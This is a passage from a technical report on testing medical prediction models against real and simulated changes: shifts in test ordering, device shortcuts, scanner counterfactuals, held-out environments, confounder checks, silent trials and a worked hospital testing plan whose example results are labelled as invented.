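In the last row, an untested sick patient counts 1.9 times as much as before. The model's worst-case accuracy ranges from 16% to 69%, depending on the limits. A predictor that ignored the test would have no other input, so it would be right half the time in every row. It would beat the model only in the row that permits any change.

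The limits can also be too narrow. If a pandemic led the hospital to test everybody, the model's accuracy would be about 62%, below the supposed worst case of 69%. Thams and colleagues warn that a test that omits important real changes can create false confidence.

With many parameters, the worst case is hard to find because the reweighted loss can have many local peaks and a few heavily weighted records can dominate it. Thams and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function of the parameters, which is quick to maximise. They tried this on a network that classifies gender from artificial photographs of faces. Thirty-one parameters controlled how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depended on age, gender and one another. Within a limit on the total size of the change, the changes found by the quadratic method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. Those found by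 searching the reweighted loss directly lowered it only to 88.9%. The direct search also gave an estimated accuracy of 82.1%, which was too low because the search favoured changes for which the estimate happened to exaggerate the drop. However, the quadratic approximation is reliable only for small changes.

Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their method against a real change. They trained an ordinary model to diagnose sepsis in a hospital's emergency department, where doctors ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients. At a second hospital with similar patients, doctors ordered it for 23%. When q was 0.39, 23% of patients in the worst-case sample from the first hospital had also had the test, and the model's estimated accuracy on that sample was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one new hospital. The estimate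 is also a lower bound on accuracy for changes of that size, so we shouldn't expect it to match the actual accuracy exactly.

Accuracy is a poor measure here, as it was in the benchmarks. Only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, and the stress test holds that rate fixed, so a model that always predicted "no sepsis" would score 97.9% under every change in test ordering.

### Reversing an association

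Sometimes the tester suspects one particular shortcut. A heart clinic may use one recording device for healthy people at check-ups and another for sick patients, and a model may learn to recognise the device instead of the disease. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026), in *PhysioTRACE*, test for this in models of brain and heart recordings. They reweight the held-out records so that only the association between diagnosis and data source changes:

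weight(y,u) ∝ π(y,u) / p(y,u)

Here p(y,u) is the share of held-out records with diagnosis y and source u, and π(y,u) is the share the tester wants. Suppose half the patients are ill and each of two devices made half the recordings. Ill patients account for 80% of the recordings from device A and 20% of those from device B. To reverse this association, the tester gives the common combinations of diagnosis and device a weight of 0.25 and the rare ones a weight of 4. After weighting, the shares of ill patients and of each device are still one half.

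Mussabayeva and colleagues compare three versions of the held-out data. In the aligned version, diagnosis and source go together as they did in training. In the others, they are independent or reversed. A model may lose accuracy between versions for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, so the test includes a control. Both predictors use the same fixed neural network to process the recordings. The exposed predictor's final layer learned from data with the association, and the control's final layer learned from data weighted to remove it. The excess vulnerability is

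G = [AUROC_aligned − AUROC_reversed] for the exposed predictor − [AUROC_aligned − AUROC_reversed] for the control

The researchers first tried this in a case where they knew the answer. An EEG measures voltages on the scalp relative to a reference, and software can recompute the same recording with a different reference. In the exposed predictor's training data, they paired abnormal recordings with one of three references. For one of the networks, the exposed predictor's AUROC was 0.828 on the aligned data, 0.722 on the independent data and 0.599 on the reversed data. The control scored 0.768 on all three, so G was about 0.23. Changing the reference also changed the exposed predictor's output for one normal recording, which it gave a 76% chance of being abnormal under one reference, and 14% and 19% under the other two.

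When the test finds a shortcut, Mussabayeva and colleagues try to remove the part of the network's output that distinguishes the sources. They approve the removal only if it lowers G more than random removals of the same size do and causes little loss of accuracy when diagnosis and source are unrelated. The table gives the results for all five of their audits.

| Model and data | G | G after removal | Change in ordinary AUROC | Removal approved |
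|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG network trained on diagnoses | 0.197 | −0.001 | 0.000 | Yes |
| EEG network also trained to reconstruct recordings | 0.225 | 0.001 | +0.001 | Yes |
| ECGFounder (a heart model), two devices used for different patients | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.004 | Yes |
| ECGFounder, two devices used for similar patients | 0.00007 | | | No shortcut found |
| CLEF-Small (another heart model), two devices used for different patients | 0.060 | 0.022 | −0.039 | No |

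A common check for shortcuts is whether a classifier can identify the device from the network's output. ECGFounder looked worse on this check because the classifier's AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for CLEF-Small. But the predictor built on CLEF-Small relied on the device more than twice as much as the one built on ECGFounder, so information can be present in a network without affecting its predictions.

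The heart results don't show that replacing a device would harm either model. On one device 82% of recordings were normal, compared with 29% on the other, but the devices were also used for different patients in different years. A predictor given only age, sex and year of recording had a G of 0.061, about the same as CLEF-Small. The models may therefore have detected older patients rather than the device. That would also explain why removing the part of CLEF-Small that distinguished the devices reduced its accuracy so much, since age helps to predict heart disease on any device.

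Like other reweighting methods, this test needs old records of every combination, including healthy people on device B. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that, for the same reason, emergency department records can't be used to test how a model would do in intensive care, where some events occur that never occur in an emergency department.

### Redrawing an image as if from another scanner

A generative model can supply examples that nobody recorded. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, use one to estimate how a chest X-ray would have looked if another scanner had taken it, or if the patient had been of the other recorded sex. The model assumes that the scanner, the recorded sex and a set of hidden values together determine the image. The procedure is as follows:

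1. Infer the hidden values from the original image and its labels for scanner and sex.
2. Change the label for the scanner, the sex or both.
3. Generate a new image from the same hidden values and the changed label.

Keeping the hidden values is meant to preserve the patient's anatomy. The tester then runs the classifier on the new images and compares its performance on them with its performance on the originals.

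Stammel and colleagues trained classifiers to detect pneumonia on X-rays from one scanner maker or one sex, and tested them on real X-rays from the other. They also trained classifiers of breast density on mammograms from one scanner and tested them on mammograms from three others. They checked how well redrawn images had predicted the real changes in performance. For comparison, they used the usual stress tests, which alter an image's brightness, contrast, sharpness, gamma or blur. In the table, Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if they agree on half the pairs.

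| Real change | Redrawn images: direction right | Redrawn images: correlation | Redrawn images: τ | Best simple alteration: correlation | Best simple alteration: τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scanner | 100% | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 83% | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 0.47 | at most 0.36 |
| X-ray scanner and sex | 100% | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 96% | 0.69 | 0.53 | lower | lower |

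Simple alterations have two disadvantages. The classifiers' training had already included blurred and recoloured images, so they had learned to handle them. Alterations can also only damage an image, whereas classifiers trained on Philips X-rays did better on those from the other maker, IDC. Only the redrawn images predicted this improvement. However, Stammel and colleagues fixed the strength of each alteration in advance, and other strengths might have predicted the losses better.

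The high correlation for X-ray scanners overstates what the test can do. It covers 18 classifiers, nine for each direction of the change. One group did worse on the new scanner and the other did better, so a test that merely told the groups apart would produce a high correlation. The 18 classifiers form 153 pairs, 81 of which join a classifier from each group. If every classifier followed its group's average direction, the redrawn images put all 81 in the right order. A Kendall's τ of 0.49 then means that they ordered only about 33 of the other 72 pairs correctly, which is no better than guessing. A hospital could have used the test to predict whether the new scanner would help or hurt, but not which of nine candidate classifiers would degrade least. The higher τ for the combined change is more promising for choosing among classifiers.

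Redrawn images also predicted the size of some changes little or no better than simple alterations did. They did better for X-rays from the Philips scanner, where their average error was 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with at least 0.041 for any alteration. For IDC, their error was 0.032, compared with 0.031 for blurring. On one of the mammography scanners, they substantially underestimated the loss, with an error of 0.031, compared with 0.033 for the best alteration.

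The generative model's training data also included images from every scanner involved. Those images didn't need diagnoses, so the method saves a hospital the work of collecting and labelling a matched test set. The method can't test a scanner from which the hospital has no images.

### Why the direction of causation matters

The tests in Stammel and colleagues' study check that changing something irrelevant leaves the predictions alone. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define this requirement exactly. Let Z be the thing that should not matter, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been with Z set to z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant if

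f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

The requirement usually can't be checked directly because only one version of each input exists. But Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor must satisfy conditions that can be checked in ordinary data. If the outcome causes the input, the predictions must be independent of Z among cases with the same outcome. If the input causes the outcome, and Z and the outcome are related only through a common cause, the predictions must be independent of Z overall.

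Two made-up cases show why the tests aren't interchangeable. In the first, a disease causes the appearance of an X-ray, and Z is the scanner. Scanner A serves a ward where 80% of patients have the disease, and scanner B serves one where 20% do. A good model doesn't use the scanner's identity, and it flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones on both scanners. In the second, the text of a product review causes readers to vote it helpful or not, and Z is whether the review is favourable. Half of all reviews are detailed, and the model predicts "helpful" only for those. Favourable reviews are more often about books, whose buyers vote generously. Among favourable reviews, readers find 90% of detailed ones and 50% of brief ones helpful. Among unfavourable reviews, they find 50% of detailed ones and 10% of brief ones helpful.

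| Case | Positive predictions overall | Positive predictions among cases with the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray: scanner A, scanner B | 74%, 26% | 90%, 90% |
| Review: favourable, unfavourable | 50%, 50% | 64%, 83% |

Neither model uses Z, but each would fail the other's test. The X-ray model would fail the review model's test because it flags more people on scanner A, where more people are sick. The review model would fail the X-ray model's test because, among helpful reviews, the favourable ones are less often detailed, since generous readers also approve of brief ones.

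The same problem affects tests that reverse an association. If we reweight the reviews so that unfavourable ones become the more helpful group, the review model's accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, although it never used the tone of the review. Reweighting by outcome and source suits heart and brain recordings because the disease affects the recording. But when the inputs cause the outcome, it also distorts the relation the model is supposed to learn.

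Veitch and colleagues confirmed the difference on Amazon reviews by training language models with a penalty for violating one pattern or the other. One task was to predict from a review's text whether the product was clothing. The category affects the text, so the pattern to enforce is independence among products of the same category. Enforcing independence overall made the model more sensitive to swaps of favourable and unfavourable adjectives. Another task was to predict helpfulness votes, which the text causes. An ordinary model did worse than chance on this task when the association between tone and votes was reversed. Penalising dependence overall reduced the damage but somewhat lowered accuracy on the original data.

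Knowing the causal direction isn't always enough to choose the test. If the association arose because only some reviews entered the dataset, the test for a text that causes the votes can be the same as for an X-ray. Each pattern is necessary but not sufficient, so a model can show the right one and still respond to Z. Invariance is also sometimes undesirable. Enthusiastic reviewers may write in more detail, which makes their reviews more helpful. An invariant predictor has to ignore that detail, even if it would improve the predictions everywhere.

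### When the test shares the model's assumptions

Each of these tests relies on a model of the change. The tester decides which mechanisms can vary, and the simulation holds the rest fixed. Pipeline faults are among the easier changes to simulate, because engineers can rerun the faulty software on old records. Simulating changes in how doctors, patients or customers behave requires much more guesswork.

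A generative model can go wrong if its assumed causal graph omits an arrow. Suppose one scanner serves a clinic for older patients, but the graph has no link between scanner and age. The model may then associate that scanner with older bones, and make a patient look older when it is supposed to change only the scanner. An effect of age would then appear in the test as an effect of the scanner. Stammel and colleagues acknowledge that changing the recorded sex may also alter related features in this way. Their comparison with real images is the best protection against this problem, but it covers only the scanners and patients they compared.

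The danger is greater for a causal predictor, because the developer may use the same causal graph to build the predictor and to design its test. Subbaswamy and colleagues also tested a sepsis model built with the surgery estimator, which aims to keep predictions stable when doctors change how they order tests. Under simulated changes in test ordering, it held up better than the ordinary model, though the difference was statistically significant only when q was 0.1 or less. Because the simulation used real patients, it could have exposed a badly fitted model, but it could not have shown what happens if the hospital also changes how it treats or diagnoses sepsis. The comparison with the second hospital used the ordinary model.

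In the toxin example, a developer who believes that only the symptom score can shift would simulate offsets of every size to that score. The causal predictor would pass every test, because the simulation doesn't change the mechanism that the predictor depends on. If the hospital then introduced a drug that lowered the damage by 2 at every level of exposure, the causal predictor's error would be 5 and the all-feature predictor's would be 1.5.

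## Choosing tests and pass marks for a causal model

Real records from places and times with different conditions can reveal failures that a developer did not think to simulate, as long as the developer decides beforehand what the records should show. To test a model, the developer states which mechanisms should change, then holds out whole environments, tests the model's assumptions, and compares it with its rivals using fixed pass marks.

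### Stating what should change

Butler and colleagues divide the design of a healthcare model into four stages. The developer defines the outcome, inputs and places of use, draws a causal graph, checks whether enough stable inputs remain for useful predictions, and chooses a method. A square node in the graph represents the environment, like the S node in a selection diagram. The arrows missing from this node matter most for testing, because each missing arrow represents an assumption that a mechanism will stay the same across environments.

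In one case from Butler and colleagues, a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia in two years. Its inputs are a biomarker and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. Some clinics prescribe donepezil only for advanced symptoms and others at the earliest signs, so the square node points to the prescription. A model trained where doctors prescribe late would overestimate the risk where they prescribe early. Butler and colleagues would leave the prescription out of the model unless data from the new clinic allow an adjustment for its prescribing policy.

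Leaving it out is enough only if the drug doesn't change the outcome. If the drug does change it, as the preventive drug does in the toxin example, the developer should write down that the model will probably fail under a new prescribing policy.

The graph should also show how people enter the data. In another of Butler and colleagues' cases, a specialist hospital admits only very ill patients. Severe asthma and heart failure are both reasons for admission, so patients admitted without asthma tend to have worse heart failure, and asthma looks protective. The pattern changes at a community hospital with looser admission rules, although neither disease has changed.

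Definitions can change too. In 2016, doctors redefined sepsis by organ failure instead of inflammation, so the same label began to cover different patients. A developer can't tell from a score against the new label whether the old relation held, and would first have to relabel some old records.

### Holding out whole environments

A random split puts patients from every hospital, year and device into both the training and the test data. The model can then score well by using quirks of those hospitals, years and devices that don't occur elsewhere. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this inflates scores, using 103,438 ECG recordings from five sources in China, the United States and Europe.

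The study set aside each of five sources in turn and used the other four to estimate how well a model would do on it. It made one estimate from random splits of the four sources' pooled records and another by leaving out each of the four in turn. It then trained a model on all four and measured its actual AUROC on the source set aside. The table shows how far each estimated AUROC was from the actual one. The typical error is the root mean square over the five sources.

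| Model | Random split: average error | Source left out: average error | Random split: typical error | Source left out: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet (a neural network) | +0.112 | −0.006 | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer (a neural network) | +0.040 | −0.030 | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 | +0.001 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 | +0.004 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

Random splits overestimated performance for every model. Holding out whole sources removed most of this bias, but for the two neural networks a single estimate was hardly more reliable than one from a random split.

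Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, describe testing on another dataset as an approximation to testing under an intervention. The approximation is poor if the datasets don't differ in the thing that will change, such as when all the hospitals use the same software. Splitting the data by date mixes together everything that changed after that date.

The developer therefore needs a separate held-out set for each kind of change: records made after a guideline's date, records from one software version, patients from one district, and readings from one device. This recommendation is an inference from the failures described earlier, and it extends the design of Leinonen and colleagues, who split only by source. The developer can separate changes that arrive on different dates. Suppose one hospital adopts a guideline in January and new software in June, and another does the reverse.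 From January to June each hospital has only one of the changes, so the developer can compare each hospital's results with that hospital's earlier records. If both changes arrive on the same day everywhere, no split can separate them.

### Testing whether the stable relation is stable

A model can score well on a held-out environment because two errors cancel, or badly because the patients there are harder to predict. To test the claimed relation itself, the developer can freeze the model, apply it to the held-out environment and fit

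log-odds of the outcome = a + b · (predicted log-odds)

If the relation held, a will be close to 0 and b close to 1. If b is 1 and a is below 0, the model overestimates everyone's risk. If b is below 1, its predictions are too extreme.

A predictor can pass this check without being causal, as the toxin example showed. Yang and colleagues note that their test checks invariance, and that the further condition they need to identify the causal predictor is generally untestable.

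### Testing the graph

A causal graph implies that some variables are independent once others are known. In the lung cancer graph, smoking and weight loss should be unrelated among people with the same cancer status. Even good graphs fail some of these checks, because of hidden confounders and unreliable statistical tests, so a count of failures means little alone. Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, compare it with the counts for graphs of the same shape whose variable names they have shuffled. At the 5% level, their rules are:

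1. If more than 5% of the shuffled graphs imply the same independences as the original, the test can't falsify the graph.
2. Otherwise, if more than 5% of the shuffled graphs fit the data at least as well, the data falsify the graph.
3. If neither applies, the data corroborate the graph but do not verify it.

The lung cancer graph is too small for this test. Its three variables can go in six orders, and two of these keep cancer in the middle, so a third of the shuffled graphs imply the same independence. One of the two is the original graph and the other reverses both arrows, so independence tests can't show whether smoking causes cancer or cancer causes smoking.

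Larger graphs can pass the test with many faults. Eulig and colleagues tried it on accepted graphs of protein signalling, car fuel consumption and a cloud computing system. All three passed, although the data contradicted 8%, 50% and 22% of their implied independences. When they added errors on purpose, the test on average rejected the graphs of all three systems once there were at least half as many errors as true arrows. The test can therefore catch a badly wrong graph, but it would probably not detect one missing arrow from new software to an input. The developer should also test each independence the predictor relies on. The permutation test is available in DoWhy, a free Python package.

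### Looking for a hidden confounder

One dataset can't reveal whether a hidden confounder is present, as Karlsson and Krijthe (2022), in *Detecting hidden confounding in observational data using multiple environments*, explain. Several environments sometimes can. Take the earlier example of a hidden variable U that raises both exposure and damage, and let average exposure α differ between clinics:

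- X₁ = α + U + N₀
- Y = X₁ + U + N₁

A regression within one clinic gives Y = 1.5·X₁ − 0.5·α, so the intercept is lower in clinics with higher average exposure α. Without the confounder U, the intercept would be zero in every clinic. Karlsson and Krijthe (2025), in *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, test for this kind of link between how an exposure arises and how the outcome seems to depend on it.

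A simpler test checks whether the relation differs between clinics. In the paper's simulations, it detected confounding best when there were few environments, but it raised false alarms when the outcome's mechanism differed between environments. The newer test tolerates such differences if they are unrelated to the differences in exposure. That assumption would fail if, for example, the clinics with the most exposed patients also had the best treatments. Fitting equations of the wrong form also raised false alarms.

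When no test detects a confounder, sensitivity analysis shows how strong an undetected one would have to be to matter. Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, prove that the bias in an estimated effect is at most

S · √( R_Y² · R_D² / (1 − R_D²) )

R_D² is the share of the remaining variation in the exposure that the confounder explains, after adjusting for the recorded variables. R_Y² is the corresponding share for the outcome, after adjusting for the exposure too. S is the outcome's remaining standard deviation divided by the exposure's. In the example, U explains half the variation in exposure and a third of what remains in damage, and S is 0.87. The bound is 0.5, which equals the gap between the estimate of 1.5 and the true effect of 1.

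Analysts often report a robustness value, which is how strong a confounder would have to be in both respects to reduce the estimate to zero. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025), a case study at Booking.com, points out that a confounder weaker than this in both respects can't explain the effect away. But the estimate can still be badly wrong. In the toxin example, it is 50% larger than the truth even though the robustness value is 79%. Anyone who plans to rely on the size of an effect should therefore decide how much error they can tolerate and calculate how strong a confounder would have to be to cause it. A confounder with a strength of only 21% in both respects is enough to cause an error of 0.2.

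Recorded variables help to judge whether such a confounder is plausible. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) calculates that a hidden variable as influential as one of the recorded features would exceed the robustness value, so it could realistically overturn the result. The same reasoning applies when an analyst applies a trial's effect to a new population. In an example from *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results* (2022), the error from leaving a variable out of the weights would have to explain 41% of the variation in the ideal weights and 41% of the variation in individual effects to reduce the effect to zero.

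### Baselines and pass marks

The benchmark results suggest comparing a causal predictor with three baselines: an all-feature predictor trained on the same records, a copy of that predictor updated with a few labelled records from the new environment, and a constant prediction of the average risk. The records used for updating must stay out of the test.

The developer should report the average error, the error in the worst environment, and calibration. In a calibrated model, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the outcome. AUROC can't replace calibration, because it stays the same if every predicted risk doubles. A small hospital can have the highest error by chance, so the error in the worst environment needs a confidence interval.

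If a causal predictor's error is higher than the all-feature predictor's by a in ordinary conditions and lower by b under the shift, its average error is lower only when the shift is present for more than a/(a + b) of the time. In the toxin example with a symptom offset of 3, a is 0.5 and b is 1.75, so the offset would have to be present more than 22% of the time. Updating the all-feature predictor promptly after a shift shortens the period in which the causal predictor has the advantage, which weakens the case for using it.

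Testers have to set pass marks before they see the results, and a single mark can mislead. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a test at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto of a model that predicts from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. Doctors considered missed cases especially harmful, so the team set the alarm threshold in advance to catch 90% of the cases needing surgery. On new patients the model caught 100%, but only because it flagged every kidney. A pass mark for missed cases therefore needs a second one for false alarms.

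### Few environments and repeated tests

A model that passes in every held-out environment may still fail often elsewhere. If the held-out environments are a random sample of those the model will meet, three passes out of three are compatible, at 95% confidence, with failure in up to 63% of future environments. Five out of five lowers that limit to 45%, ten out of ten to 26%, and 59 out of 59 to 5%.

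More records can't make up for too few environments. In simulations, Karlsson and Krijthe found that adding environments improved the detection of confounding faster than adding records to each one. Their test shuffles the pairing of exposure and outcome models across environments. Three environments allow only six pairings, so a plain permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/6.

Reusing a test environment to choose between models inflates the winner's score, just as reusing a test set does. If a developer tries 20 equally good models on one environment, and each AUROC has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of the 20 will look about 0.037 better than it is, on average. To avoid this, the developer can choose inputs and settings using environments held out from the training data, and use the final test environments only once.

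### Silent trials and monitoring

In a silent trial, a model makes predictions for current patients, but their doctors don't see the predictions. Kwong and colleagues ran one from August to December 2020. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 on a random fifth of the original data to 0.50 on the new patients. The new patients were younger, and the affected kidney was more often the right one, so the team added age and side as inputs, but the AUROC rose only to 0.51.

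The cause was the file format, as the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUROC to 0.85. Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model on both datasets and tested it on a second silent group, because they had used the first to find the fault. The retrained model had an AUROC of 0.91, caught 97% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 54% of the others.

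During a silent trial, outcomes are a fair test of the model because its predictions can't affect treatment. They stop being a fair test after release, when doctors begin to act on the predictions. The following recommendations for that period are largely inferences from the earlier failures. The hospital should log missing values, software versions and devices every day, since these can reveal a fault before any outcomes arrive. It should also record which alerts staff acted on. Monthly tests of the outcomes need a strict threshold, because twelve independent tests at the 5% level raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years. Testing at the 0.4% level each month reduces that to about 5%.

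### A plan for one hospital

Suppose a hospital wants to predict which patients with chest pain will die within 30 days. Its current model uses age, diabetes, heart rate, troponin and whether the doctor gave a blood thinner in the first hour. The developer proposes a version that leaves out the blood thinner, because doctors' habits determine who gets it. The hospital expects four changes next year.

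| Change | Arrows from the environment to | What should hold | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New guideline: blood thinners for more patients | Treatment, and through it death | Risk of death at a given severity and treatment | Two hospitals that adopted it last year |
| New record software | Recorded diabetes and heart rate | Patients and their care | A hospital that has already switched |
| New catchment area | Age, diabetes and other illness | Risk of death for given inputs | A hospital that serves a similar district |
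| New troponin assay | Recorded troponin | Heart damage and deaths | Both assays on the same blood samples |

Death is a better outcome measure here than diagnosed heart attack, because doctors use troponin to make that diagnosis. Before testing, the developer writes down predictions for the new model. It should still work in the new catchment area, and with the new software and assay once the readings are converted to the old scale, but it will probably fail under the new guideline.

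The doctors then decide how much error they can accept. The model passes if the 95% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths lies entirely between 0.8 and 1.25, and fails if the interval lies entirely outside that range. Otherwise, the result is undecided. The following results are invented.

| Change | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | Ratio (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
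| Guideline | 180 | 117 | 0.65 (0.54–0.78) | Fail |
| Software | 40 | 44 | 1.10 (0.82–1.48) | Undecided |
| Catchment area | 150 | 156 | 1.04 (0.89–1.22) | Pass |
| Assay, after conversion | 200 | 190 | 0.95 (0.82–1.10) | Pass |

The old all-feature model does even worse under the guideline. It predicts 260 deaths because it was trained on data in which doctors gave blood thinners to the sickest patients. The new model beats the old one but still fails, so the plan needs an absolute pass mark as well as a comparison.

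The two early adopters may provide better care, so the developer also applies the new model to their records from before the guideline. If the ratio in those records was close to 1, something that changed at about the time of the guideline lowered the risk, and the drug is the most likely explanation. The developer could rescale the predictions using one of the two hospitals and test them on the other. But with about 58 deaths at each, even a ratio of exactly 1 would have an interval of 0.77 to 1.29, so the rescaled model could not yet pass.

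The software result could take about a year to settle at a hospital with 20 deaths a month. If the ratio stayed at 1.10, the interval would fit inside the range only after about 235 deaths. The hospital can check more quickly by running last month's raw data through both systems and comparing diabetes and heart rate patient by patient, because the software can affect the predictions only by altering the inputs.

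The hospital should introduce the four changes at least a few months apart where it can, and run the new model silently through each. After release, a ratio of 0.7 could mean that the model overestimates risk or that its alerts are saving lives. The log of which alerts staff acted on helps distinguish the two, but not conclusively, because staff choose which alerts to answer, as they did with TREWS. Randomly delaying some alerts would avoid that problem, if an ethics committee allowed it.
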